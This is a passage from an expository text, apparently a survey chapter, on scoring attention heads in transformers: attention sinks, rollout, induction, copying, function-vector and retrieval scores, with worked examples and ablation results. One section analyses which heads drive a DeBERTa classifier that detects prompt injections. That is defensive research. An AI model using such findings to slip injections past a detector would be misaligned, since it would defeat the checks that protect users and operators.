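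However, a large write norm does not show what kind of information a head moves. The layer with the largest average norm was also the best layer in that test. But when the researchers matched German words to the English word the model was about to produce, the layer with the largest norm had an error rate of 83%, against 41.4% for the best layer. In these tests, the researchers compared the norms with reference alignments and did not ablate any heads.

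### Attention sinks

In models that generate text, the first token often gets the largest attention weight, whatever it is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, discovered how much models depend on this token while trying to run them on very long texts. To save memory, they kept only the keys and values of the most recent tokens. This worked until the text grew long enough to push out the first tokens, and then the predictions of several models collapsed.

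Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. With only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a long book. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing the first four with line breaks gave 5.60, so the original words hardly mattered. The size of the effect varied between models. Without the first tokens, Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only from about 12 to 18.

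Xiao and colleagues called these tokens attention sinks. In Llama-2-7B, they found that heads in every layer above the first two attended heavily to the first token. They attributed this to the softmax, which makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when no token is relevant, so the spare weight has to go somewhere. The first token is a convenient place for it because every later token in a causal model can attend to it.

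The same reasoning explains the collapse. As in the earlier example with tokens A, B and C, a head that can no longer attend to its most heavily weighted token gives the others more weight. If the first token had a weight of 0.9, each remaining weight becomes ten times as large, and a head that had been adding very little to the residual stream now adds a large vector.

However, removing a token from memory deletes both its key and its value. The line-break test rules out the words' meaning as the cause of the collapse, but it leaves open whether the models also rely on a constant vector that they collect from the sink. Xiao and colleagues trained small models from scratch with a dedicated place for spare attention. A model with an extra learned token at the start of every text needed only that token for stable predictions. Another model, which had an option equivalent to a token whose key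 and value are both zero, still did somewhat better with several of the text's first tokens in memory.

The softmax forces spare attention to go somewhere, but this doesn't explain why models have so much of it. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue from theory and experiments that sinks prevent over-mixing. Attention repeatedly combines vectors from different tokens, which over many layers can make them too similar to tell apart. A head that attends mostly to the first token takes little from the others, which limits this mixing. Barbero and colleagues also found that context length, depth and how developers pack training texts together influence the sinks.

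### Why a position is not the token printed there

Even away from attention sinks, the word with a large attention weight may not be the original source of the information. In "A report about the Impressionists", an early head might copy the information that "report" is singular into the residual stream at "about". If a later head at "Impressionists" attends to "about", it can copy that information from there. A heat map for the later head would highlight "about", although the information came from "report".

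Jain and Wallace suspected that this kind of mixing caused the low correlations in their recurrent models, where every vector can reflect the whole text. They also tested a simpler encoder that processes each word separately before the attention layer. The correlation between attention weights and gradients rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 on IMDb reviews, and from 0.17 to 0.84 on the second of three question-answering tasks about short artificial stories. The two encoders differ in other ways too, but we would expect this increase if mixing was the main problem.

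Abnar and Zuidema tested whether attention weights reflect how much each input word affects a transformer's prediction. They trained a model with six layers and eight heads per layer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They then replaced each input word in turn with a placeholder for an unknown word and recorded how much the predicted probability changed. The attention weights from the classification token had a rank correlation with these changes of 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third, and 0.29 in the last.

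MLPs can change which words a position's vector mostly reflects, even though they don't move information between positions. For example, if the vector at "Impressionists" contains information from both "report" and "about", a neuron that responds to the part from "report" can amplify that part.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) extended the norm-based method to feed-forward blocks in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*. They used integrated gradients because simple algebra can't split a nonlinear function of a sum into one part per word. Integrated gradients scales the inputs up from zero and accumulates the derivatives along the way, so the parts add up exactly to the output. They then mapped which words contributed to each vector before and after each step, and scored the change between the maps as 1 minus their rank correlation.

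MLPs changed the maps by an average of 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2, and layer normalisation changed them by 0.27 and 0.38. The MLPs often strengthened links between pieces of the same word, such as "stud" and "ies" in GPT-2. The residual connection and normalisation around an MLP tended to weaken its effect. Tracing information through attention weights alone misses all these changes.

### Attention rollout

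Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout as a way to trace a position's contents back to the input words. For layer $l$, let $W^{(l)}$ be the matrix of attention weights averaged over heads, with one row for each attending token. Rollout mixes it equally with the identity matrix $I$, which represents the part of the stream that stays where it is, and multiplies the results through the layers:

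$$A^{(l)} = 0.5\,W^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde A^{(l)} = A^{(l)}\tilde A^{(l-1)}, \qquad \tilde A^{(1)} = A^{(1)}$$

Each row of $\tilde A^{(l)}$ estimates how much of a position's vector comes from each input token. The matrix multiplication sums over every route from the token to the position, and each route contributes the product of the weights along it.

For example, a two-layer causal model might process the tokens "report", "about" and "Impressionists". The first token can attend only to itself. The other weights are as follows.

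| Attending token | "report" | "about" | "Impressionists" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "about", layer 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| "Impressionists", layer 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| "Impressionists", layer 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

After mixing with the identity matrix, the layer-2 row for "Impressionists" becomes (0.05, 0.4, 0.55). The layer-1 rows become (1, 0, 0) for "report", (0.45, 0.55, 0) for "about" and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) for "Impressionists". The share that comes from "report" is then

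$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.45 + 0.55 \times 0.05 = 0.2575$$

The largest term, 0.18, is the route through "about". The share of "about" is 0.2475, and that of "Impressionists" itself is 0.495. In layer 2, "Impressionists" gives "about" eight times as much attention as "report", but rollout gives "report" a slightly larger share than "about".

Rollout corrects for mixing but still treats attention weights as amounts of information. If the value vector at "about" in layer 2 had a length of zero, the route through "about" would carry nothing, but rollout would still give it 0.18. Rollout also has no negative numbers, so if one head adds a vector and another subtracts it, the two cancel but rollout counts the attention of both. It ignores MLPs and assumes that the stream keeps half of its old content at every layer, regardless of the size of the heads' writes.

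Sinks make these problems worse. Abnar and Zuidema's model was not causal, but they warned that rollout would favour early tokens in causal models. Suppose every later token attends to the first with a weight of 0.8 in each of 12 layers. Mixing with the identity matrix halves this to 0.4, so the share from all other tokens shrinks to 0.6 of its previous value at each layer. After 12 layers it is $0.6^{12}$, or about 0.002. Rollout would then attribute about 99.8% of each later token's final vector to the first token, even though that token may have supplied almost nothing.

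In the verb experiment, rollout still did much better than raw attention. In the last layer, its rank correlation with the effect of replacing words was 0.71, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema also tested attention flow, which treats weights as the capacities of pipes and finds the largest total flow from each word. It scored 0.70, but Ferrando and colleagues note that researchers seldom use it because it takes too much computation. On a sentiment task with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, rollout and raw attention both correlated only weakly with gradients in the last layer (0.13 and 0.09).

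*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticises these tests because they compare rollout only with scores computed from the same network. It proposes a replacement that includes gradients and removes negative contributions, which gives a separate map for each possible answer. According to Ferrando and colleagues, more recent methods try to expand the whole model into a sum of terms for each input word, including approximate terms for the MLPs.

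### Combining size and direction in the 2026 influence score

Some newer measures aim to identify the heads that matter for a decision and give up the detail about where their information came from. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) developed an influence score for a DeBERTa model that detects prompt injections, which are inputs designed to make a language model ignore its instructions. For head $h$ in layer $k$, the score is

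$$S_{k,h} = \Delta_{k,h}\, C_{k,h}\, \alpha_k$$

Here $\Delta_{k,h}$ is the head's direct effect on the difference between the "injection" and "benign" logits, ignoring normalisation. $C_{k,h}$ is the head's share of its layer's attention output, and $\alpha_k$ is the layer's share of the contributions from all layers. The score is one number per head for each text, so it doesn't show which tokens the head attended to.

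The shares depend on how close a head's write $z$ is to the total output $r$, measured as $\max(\lVert r\rVert_1 - \lVert z-r\rVert_1,\, 0)$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. Suppose three heads write (2, 1), (−2, 1) and (3, 2), for a total of (3, 4). Their closeness is 3, 0 and 5, so their shares are 3/8, 0 and 5/8. If the target reads the first number, the second head has a direct effect of −2, but its influence score is zero because it writes against the total. The score can therefore miss heads that strongly oppose the rest of their layer.

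Bouger and colleagues tested the score by ablation on about 30,000 prompts, a third of them attacks. They ranked heads separately for the attacks the model caught and the benign prompts it let through. For each group, they removed the top six heads by the full score, by direct effect alone, and by share alone. A negative number in the table means the model got more prompts right after the ablation.

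| Prompts used to rank heads | Ranking | Fall in F1 | Fall in attacks caught | Fall in benign prompts let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | Full score | 0.014 | 257 | −50 |
| Attacks caught | Direct effect | 0.009 | 161 | −32 |
| Attacks caught | Share | 0.007 | 117 | −8 |
| Benign, let through | Full score | 0.009 | 138 | 9 |
| Benign, let through | Direct effect | 0.015 | 273 | −47 |
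| Benign, let through | Share | 0.009 | 130 | 8 |

For the attacks, removing the heads chosen using the full score did the most damage. For the benign prompts, removing those chosen using direct effect alone lowered F1 more. Removing the heads that the full score picked out for benign prompts lost only 9 of about 20,000 correct decisions and made the model miss 138 more attacks, so those heads had little to do with recognising benign prompts. Bouger and colleagues conclude that combining the measures works best, but their results support this only for the attacks. All the effects are small, which they attribute to other heads compensating for the missing ones.

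### Information spread over several heads

A single head may also be the wrong unit for studying how information moves. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team trained a multitoken transcoder to replace an attention layer in an 18-layer transformer. The transcoder has 100,000 features, each of which picks up one kind of information at the attended-to token and writes a fixed vector at the attending token. To move the information, a feature can use any weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns. The team asked readers to treat these findings like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

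When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to one head, the replacement layer usually needed two to four times as many active features to match the original layer as well as the unrestricted version did. The features were also harder to interpret and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. This suggests that several heads often jointly move one kind of information. If so, a head with a modest attention weight might supply part of a large transfer, and its own heat map would not show the whole transfer.

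Some features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. No single head can do this, because attention weights are always positive, but a combination of heads can subtract one pattern from another. Other evidence suggests that some information is spread across layers. An autoencoder trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error.

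They judged these methods mainly by how accurately they reproduced the original model's internal vectors and by inspecting the features, not by intervening on the original heads. The transcoders also take the original attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why a head attends to one token and not another. The team calls this the biggest remaining question. Their first attempts to break attention patterns into simple features had limited success. In almost every version, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the result. These features attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

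## The induction score

The induction features in Jermyn and colleagues' transcoder are named after induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. When the current token has appeared earlier in the text, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and raises that token's logit, so after A B … A it predicts B. The induction score is the share of a head's attention that follows this pattern on a test sequence. Like other role scores, it can be computed without a target output.

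### How two heads complete a repeated pattern

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book as an example. A model with induction heads gets better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", which appears several times. The same model gets worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times "Mrs" appeared earlier.

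A single head can't do this. At a later "Mrs", the head has to find "Dursley" by the word that came before it. But a head computes its key at "Dursley" from the residual stream there, which at first holds only that word and its position. At every token, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends to the token before and copies its identity into the current token's stream, so the stream at "Dursley" also encodes "preceded by Mrs". The induction head's query at the later "Mrs" matches this part of the key, and its value and output matrices copy "Dursley" forward. Since the two heads have to be in different layers, a standard one-layer model never develops induction heads.

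Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence of a second method in GPT-2. At the later "Mrs", a head in an earlier layer attends to the first "Mrs" and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, in a comment published with the paper, reported how well the first description fits two-layer models without MLPs. His team replaced each head's attention with an idealised pattern and compared the resulting damage with the damage from ablating the head. For the previous-token head, the ideal pattern preserved 99% of its contribution to the model's predictions. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact matches of A B … A preserved about 65%, so the description misses about a third of the head's contribution even in these small models. Adding matches on two preceding tokens preserved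 another 10%.

### Calculating the score

The usual test sequence is $N$ random tokens followed by an exact copy. Random tokens matter because a model may already know that "Francisco" tends to follow "San", and could predict it without looking back. For each token in the second copy, the researcher takes the head's attention weight on the token that followed the earlier occurrence, and averages:

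$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N} a_{i,\,i-N+1}$$

Take the four tokens "lamp river seven cloud" and repeat them once, which gives positions 1 to 8. The weights below are invented.

| Attending token | Weight on the token after the earlier occurrence | Weight on the earlier occurrence itself |
|---|---|---|
| 5, "lamp" | 0.8 (on 2, "river") | 0.05 (on 1, "lamp") |
| 6, "river" | 0.9 (on 3, "seven") | 0.02 (on 2, "river") |
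| 7, "seven" | 0.7 (on 4, "cloud") | 0.05 (on 3, "seven") |
| 8, "cloud" | 0.6 (on 5, "lamp") | 0.08 (on 4, "cloud") |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.05 |

This head's induction score is 0.75. Leaving out the last token, as *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) does, would raise it to 0.8, but the difference disappears with a long sequence. A head that attended equally to every permitted token would score about 0.16 here. With 50 tokens repeated once, it would score 0.014, so a longer sequence separates induction heads more clearly from other heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) finds top scores between 0.869 and 0.978 in eight small open models, against a chance level of about 0.011.

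The score uses attention weights along one diagonal line of the heat map, so the attended-to tokens must be kept separate. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) shows this line in small trained models, $N-1$ places below the main diagonal. The line for previous-token heads is one place below the main diagonal. Averaging reduces the induction line to one number, which doesn't show how the head behaves on individual tokens or off the line. In GPT-2 small, head 1 in layer 5 has the highest score, and *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) shows that this head attends mostly to the beginning-of-text token during the first copy. The head seems to use that token as an attention sink until there is something to match.

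A head's score on repeated sequences also doesn't show how long a match the head needs. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses features from a sparse autoencoder to compare that head with another induction head in the same layer. The first seems to specialise in matches of two or more tokens, and the second mostly handles shorter ones. In the test sequence, at least two tokens match at every position after the start of the second copy, so both kinds of head can score well.

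### The copying score

An attention weight indicates only where information comes from, so Olsson and colleagues require an induction head to have two properties. The first is the attention pattern, which they call prefix matching. The second is copying, meaning the head raises the logit of the token it attends to.

To measure copying, they run the head on 25 random tokens and convert its output directly into logits, skipping later layers. They subtract the mean logit, keep only the increases, and compare the increase for the attended-to token with the increases for all tokens in the sample. They then rescale the result so that 1 means the head raises only the attended-to token's logit and −1 means it raises only the logits of other tokens.

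This score has the opposite gap. A head that always attends to the current token and copies it would have a high copying score and an induction score of zero. The copying score also misses anything that later layers do with the head's output. Olsson and colleagues give three examples from a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters:

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
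| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The translation head works on a sentence given in English, French and German. It attends to the word in an earlier language whose translation comes next, but doesn't always raise the right logit directly. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process its output first. The pattern-matching head works on lines such as "June grape: 1", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. The scores are computed on random tokens, so they don't show either ability.

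In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads had high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores. A researcher who used only the attention-based score would count these as induction heads, although they mainly raise the logits of other tokens.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues asked whether induction heads explain in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to better predict later text. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token.

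"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of the context than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 early in training and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same short window. Ordinary one-layer models showed neither the jump nor these heads.

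This evidence is only correlational. During that window, models might learn to combine heads in different layers, which would make both induction and other mechanisms possible. Olsson and colleagues also had only 14 or 15 training snapshots for the larger models, so they couldn't time the two changes precisely.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes an experiment that changed the architecture so that each token's key could include part of the previous token's key, which lets a single layer do induction. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This supports a causal link between induction and in-context learning, although larger models may also rely on other mechanisms.

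The strongest evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" comes from ablating heads one at a time in models with up to six layers. Each ablation set the head's write to zero but kept later heads' attention patterns as they were in the normal run. In models without MLPs, induction heads accounted for almost all of the loss difference between early and late tokens. In small models with MLPs, the paper describes the evidence that induction heads were the main mechanism as only suggestive, because heads and MLPs can interact. It includes no head ablations in the full-scale models, so the case for those models rests on correlations, examples and their similarity to small models.

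A high score also didn't guarantee the expected effect. In one six-layer model with MLPs, ablating one of the induction heads changed the loss difference in the opposite direction from ablating the others. In a six-layer model without MLPs, ablating a head that was not an induction head largely reversed the change in behaviour from that early window.

Later ablations that removed many heads gave clear results. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tests models on artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

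Removing only the highest-scoring head is a weaker test. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing that head significantly reduced copying in three models compared with removing one of 24 random heads, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Redundancy is a likely reason. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) finds that several induction heads in a small model do the same job, and that several previous-token heads can each provide their input.

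### Different quantities under similar names

Some researchers score attention to the earlier occurrence of the current token. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) calls this the duplicate token score and lists it separately from the induction score. The lines for the two scores are only one place apart on the heat map, but they can give very different results. The head in the worked example has an induction score of 0.75 and a duplicate token score of 0.05, compared with 1 and 0 for a perfect induction head.

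A same-token score of a few hundredths is therefore no evidence that a model lacks induction heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a copying task in which a model is given five tokens, a target, ten distractors and the same five tokens again, and has to predict the target. Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters predict it correctly at least 92.9% of the time. If the heads responsible attend to the target, as induction heads do, they have little attention left for the token before it, so their same-token scores would be low.

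The same-token score can help identify the earlier head in GPT-2's second method. That head attends to the previous occurrence of the current token to find that occurrence's position, so it would have a high same-token score and a low induction score.

Olsson and colleagues' paper defines prefix matching confusingly. Since a correction in September 2022, the definition has described it as attention to tokens that "were followed by" the current one. Read literally, that means the token before the earlier occurrence of the current token, but the paper's next sentence shows that they mean the token induction predicts will come next. Anyone comparing published scores has to check the formula as well as the name.

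Another variant, from *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), measures copying by intervention and separates heads that copy the next token from heads that copy a whole word of several tokens. When a phrase containing "windowpane" repeats in Llama-2-7B's input, the next-token heads attend to "window" and the whole-word heads attend to the last token, "ane". The usual induction score counts only attention to the next token, so it excludes attention to "ane".

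### Induction heads against function-vector heads

In-context learning can also mean, more narrowly, learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether induction heads or function-vector heads matter more for this kind of learning. A function vector encodes which task the examples demonstrate, such as giving a word's opposite.

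To compute a head's function-vector score, researchers average its output over prompts with ten correct examples of a task. They then shuffle the example answers, so that the examples no longer show the task, and replace the head's output on these prompts with that average. The score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer, averaged over tasks. Unlike the induction score, it measures the effect of an intervention on a target output.

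The study covered 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, no head was in the top 2% on both the induction score and the function-vector score, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores were related. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score.

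Yin and Steinhardt ablated the top 1% to 20% of heads by each score, or about 10 to 205 of the 1,024 heads in the largest Pythia model. They replaced each ablated head's output with its average and measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they hadn't used for scoring, with randomly chosen heads as a control. Ablating function-vector heads reduced accuracy the most, especially in larger models. Ablating induction heads also reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads.

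They then repeated the test but spared any head in the top 2% on the other score. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. Much of the apparent effect of induction heads on these tasks had therefore come from heads that scored high on both measures. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head had similar effects.

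This test favours the function-vector score because that score already measures a head's effect on few-shot tasks, though not the same ones. Sparing the top 2% also separates the groups only partly, because function-vector heads just below the cut-off can still have high induction scores. Even so, a high induction score alone was a poor predictor of a head's effect on few-shot accuracy in the larger models.

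In models with more than 345 million parameters, however, removing induction heads affected Olsson and colleagues' loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did. The gap shrank as model size increased. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, removing either type of head had little more effect than random ablation. Studies that disagreed about induction heads were partly measuring different abilities.

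A head's role can also change during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may be polysemantic, performing both functions and spreading their attention over more patterns. But ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores still did a lot of damage, which makes this second explanation less likely.

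### Induction heads and recalling things in order

Bajaj and colleagues tested a task much closer to what the induction score measures. They gave models 500 common words in random order, repeated one word from the middle, and recorded the probability the models gave to the word that had followed it the first time. They averaged over 5,000 shuffles and tested base and instruction-tuned versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They removed between 1 and 300 heads, either in order of induction score or at random from outside the top 300.

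The table gives the probability of the following word. Guessing evenly among the 500 words would give each a probability of 0.2%. For the instruction-tuned models, the first column comes from a run with one random head removed.

| Model | Nearly or fully intact | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.93% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
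| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.17% | 0.03% | 0.27% |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 7.13% | 0.21% | 0.48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.17% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 4.37% | 1.42% | 6.87% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | 0.54% | 0.02% | 0.59% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 0.50% | 0.16% | 1.44% |

Removing induction heads lowered the probability in every model, though Llama had little tendency to repeat the order even before the removal. Removing random heads usually raised the probability, perhaps because some of those heads normally suppress copying. In base Gemma, however, removing random heads lowered it almost as much as removing induction heads did.

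A second task gave the models ten lists of 14 letters, each followed by the same list, and had them reproduce the last one. Only Llama and Qwen learned it reliably. Instruction-tuned Llama followed a letter with the correct next one 98% of the time. This fell to 28% with 50 induction heads removed and to 90% with 50 random heads removed. For instruction-tuned Qwen, removing 50 induction heads reduced the figure from 97% to zero, while removing 50 random heads did no harm. But Qwen also fell to zero with 100 random heads removed, so the comparison is informative only when the model can still do the task without the random heads.

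Bajaj and colleagues report puzzlingly high scores. The average is between 0.26 and 0.54 in each model, and they write that most heads score close to it. By their formula, a head that attended equally to all tokens would score about 0.0007, and Yin and Steinhardt found that most heads score low. Bajaj and colleagues may have rescaled the scores without saying so. A simple rescaling would not affect the ablations, which depend only on the order of the heads, but it would mean the scores can't be compared with those in other studies.

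## Retrieval scores in long documents and images

The induction score uses a repeated sequence of random tokens, but in practice people more often want a model to find one fact in a long document. Greg Kamradt published a test of this ability in 2023, called the needle in a haystack. The tester hides a short sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that the needle answers. Varying the text length and the needle's position shows whether the model can retrieve information from anywhere in its input.

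Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used this test to find the attention heads that retrieve information from the text. One of their needles was a tip for visitors to San Francisco, to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. They checked by hand that the models couldn't answer their questions from memory, so a correct answer had to come from the text.

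### Counting copied tokens

While the model writes its answer, Wu and colleagues check each head at every output token. The head gets credit if its largest attention weight falls inside the needle, on the same token that the model is about to output. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, state this condition compactly. In the notation used so far, with $y$ for the output token, $x_j$ for the token at position $j$ and $K$ for the needle's positions, the head copies $y$ if

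$$x_{j^*} = y \quad\text{and}\quad j^* \in K, \qquad\text{where } j^* = \arg\max_j a_{ij}$$

The retrieval score for one test is the share of the needle's tokens that the head copies:

$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{|g \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here $g$ is the set of tokens the head copied and $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle. If the needle has ten tokens and the head copies nine of them, the head's score is 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, using three needles, 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and ten needle positions for each length.

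The score uses only the position of the largest weight, so a weight of 0.9 on the right token counts the same as a weight of 0.1, provided no other token gets more. The score also overlaps with the induction score. Suppose the model has written "eat a" and is about to write "sandwich". A head's score rises if it attends from "a" to "sandwich" in the needle, the token that followed "a" there. An induction head does this, so it could score well without having helped the model find the needle.

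### Which heads passed, and what happened without them

Wu and colleagues tested older models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families. In each model, between 45% and 73% of the heads scored zero, and only about 3–6% scored above 0.1, the threshold for counting as a retrieval head. Further training mostly left these heads in place. A base model's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with those of its chat or long-context versions.

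An average score of 0.3 could come from a head that copies 30% of every needle or from one that copies the whole needle in 30% of the tests. Wu and colleagues therefore also counted how often each head copied at least one token. In a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, 12 heads did so in every test, while weaker heads did so only for certain words or in certain texts.

They then ablated heads and tested the models on new needles. Removing the 50 highest-scoring heads brought every model's needle score below 50 out of 100, while removing the same number of random non-retrieval heads lowered it much less. When only the strongest heads were removed, the models tended to recall part of the needle. As more were removed, the models increasingly made up fluent but wrong answers, and the remaining retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token, an attention sink.

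In Mistral-7B-Instruct, removing retrieval heads also cut F1 scores by up to 23.1% on questions about recent news articles. It hurt step-by-step reasoning too, which requires looking back at the question and at earlier steps. It made little difference when the model answered exam questions directly, presumably because the model then relied on knowledge stored in its weights.

### Heads that transform what they read

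A head can retrieve information without copying the token it attends to. If it attends to "Paris" and raises the logit of "France", the two tokens don't match, so its retrieval score is zero. The translation head that Olsson and colleagues described would have the same problem, since it attends to a word in one language to help predict a word in another.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, tested the retrieval score on NoLiMa, a version of the needle test in which the model has to understand the hidden passage and can't simply repeat it. The top head's average retrieval score was 0.97 on ordinary needle tests but 0.03 on NoLiMa. Gema et al. attribute this drop to the score's matching rule, not to a change in how the heads retrieve information.

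Their alternative, LOCOS (for logit-contribution scoring), measures how much each head directly raises the logit of the correct answer. Let $u_y$ be the column of the unembedding matrix for the answer token $y$. The contribution from attended-to token $j$ is

$$\phi_{ij} = a_{ij}\,(v_j W_O)\cdot u_y$$

This is the direct effect on the answer's logit, leaving out the final normalisation. LOCOS then compares the contributions from inside and outside the hidden passage. If the passage has $m$ tokens and the whole input has $n$, the score at one answer token is

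$$S_i = \sum_{j\in K}\phi_{ij} \;-\; \frac{m}{n-m}\sum_{j\notin K}\phi_{ij}$$

The fraction scales the total from outside the passage down to the passage's length, so a head that raises the answer's logit equally from every position scores zero. The final score is the average of $S_i$ over all correct answer tokens in the tests where the model produced more than half of the expected answer.

### A worked example

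Gema and colleagues illustrate the method with invented but typical numbers. A 12-token passage sits in a text of 3,000 tokens, and the answer is "Yuki". The head's attention weight on "Kiasma", a museum mentioned in the passage, is only 0.08. But the mapped value there has a large component of about 16.25 in the direction of "Yuki", so the contribution is 0.08 × 16.25 = 1.3.

Across all 12 tokens of the passage, the contributions sum to 4.7. Across the other 2,988 tokens, they sum to 58.3, and scaling for length gives

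$$\frac{12}{2988}\times 58.3 \approx 0.23$$

The score is therefore 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. Another head might give "Kiasma" a weight of 0.30 but write at right angles to the "Yuki" direction. A heat map would highlight this head, although its contribution from "Kiasma" is zero. Attending to "Kiasma" would not count toward either head's retrieval score, because the model doesn't output that word.

The contributions from each attended-to token have to stay separate until the last step because two heads with the same total direct effect can have different scores. In this example, the head's total direct effect is 4.7 + 58.3 = 63, and 93% of it comes from outside the passage. A head that spread the same total evenly over all 3,000 tokens would have 0.25 inside the passage and 0.25 in the scaled outside total, for a score of zero.

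Like other direct effects, LOCOS misses influence that passes through later layers. It also uses a single logit rather than a difference between two, so it can give a high score to a head that raises many tokens' logits together when it reads the passage.

### Removing the heads that LOCOS selects

To compare the scores, Gema and colleagues ablated the heads that each score ranked highest and tested the models on 800 NoLiMa questions that they hadn't used to score the heads. They ablated a head by replacing its query with the query's average, so the query no longer directed the head's attention according to the text. They graded the answers with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that the model's answer shares with the correct one. Without ablation, Qwen3-8B scored 0.401.

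| Ranking used to choose heads in Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L with 5 heads removed | ROUGE-L with 50 heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Retrieval score, ordinary needle tests | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Retrieval score, NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Removing random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. The study also covered two larger Qwen3 models, Gemma-3 12B and 27B, and OLMo-3.1 32B. Removing 50 LOCOS heads reduced the score to nearly zero in five of the six models and to about 0.1 or less in Qwen3-32B.

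LOCOS differs from the retrieval score in several ways, so Gema and colleagues also tested a version that replaces $\phi_{ij}$ with the attention weight and keeps the comparison between inside and outside. On Qwen3-8B, removing the top 50 heads by this score resulted in a ROUGE-L of 0.148. About half of LOCOS's advantage over the retrieval score in this model therefore comes from changes other than measuring what the heads write, such as dropping the requirement that the tokens match.

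The direction of the write mattered more in Qwen3-32B, where the attention-only version left 0.346 and LOCOS left 0.077. The two versions did about equally well on Qwen3-14B and OLMo. LOCOS was more reliable across the six models, but the attention-only version did better on Gemma-3-27B, where removing 20 heads left 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS.

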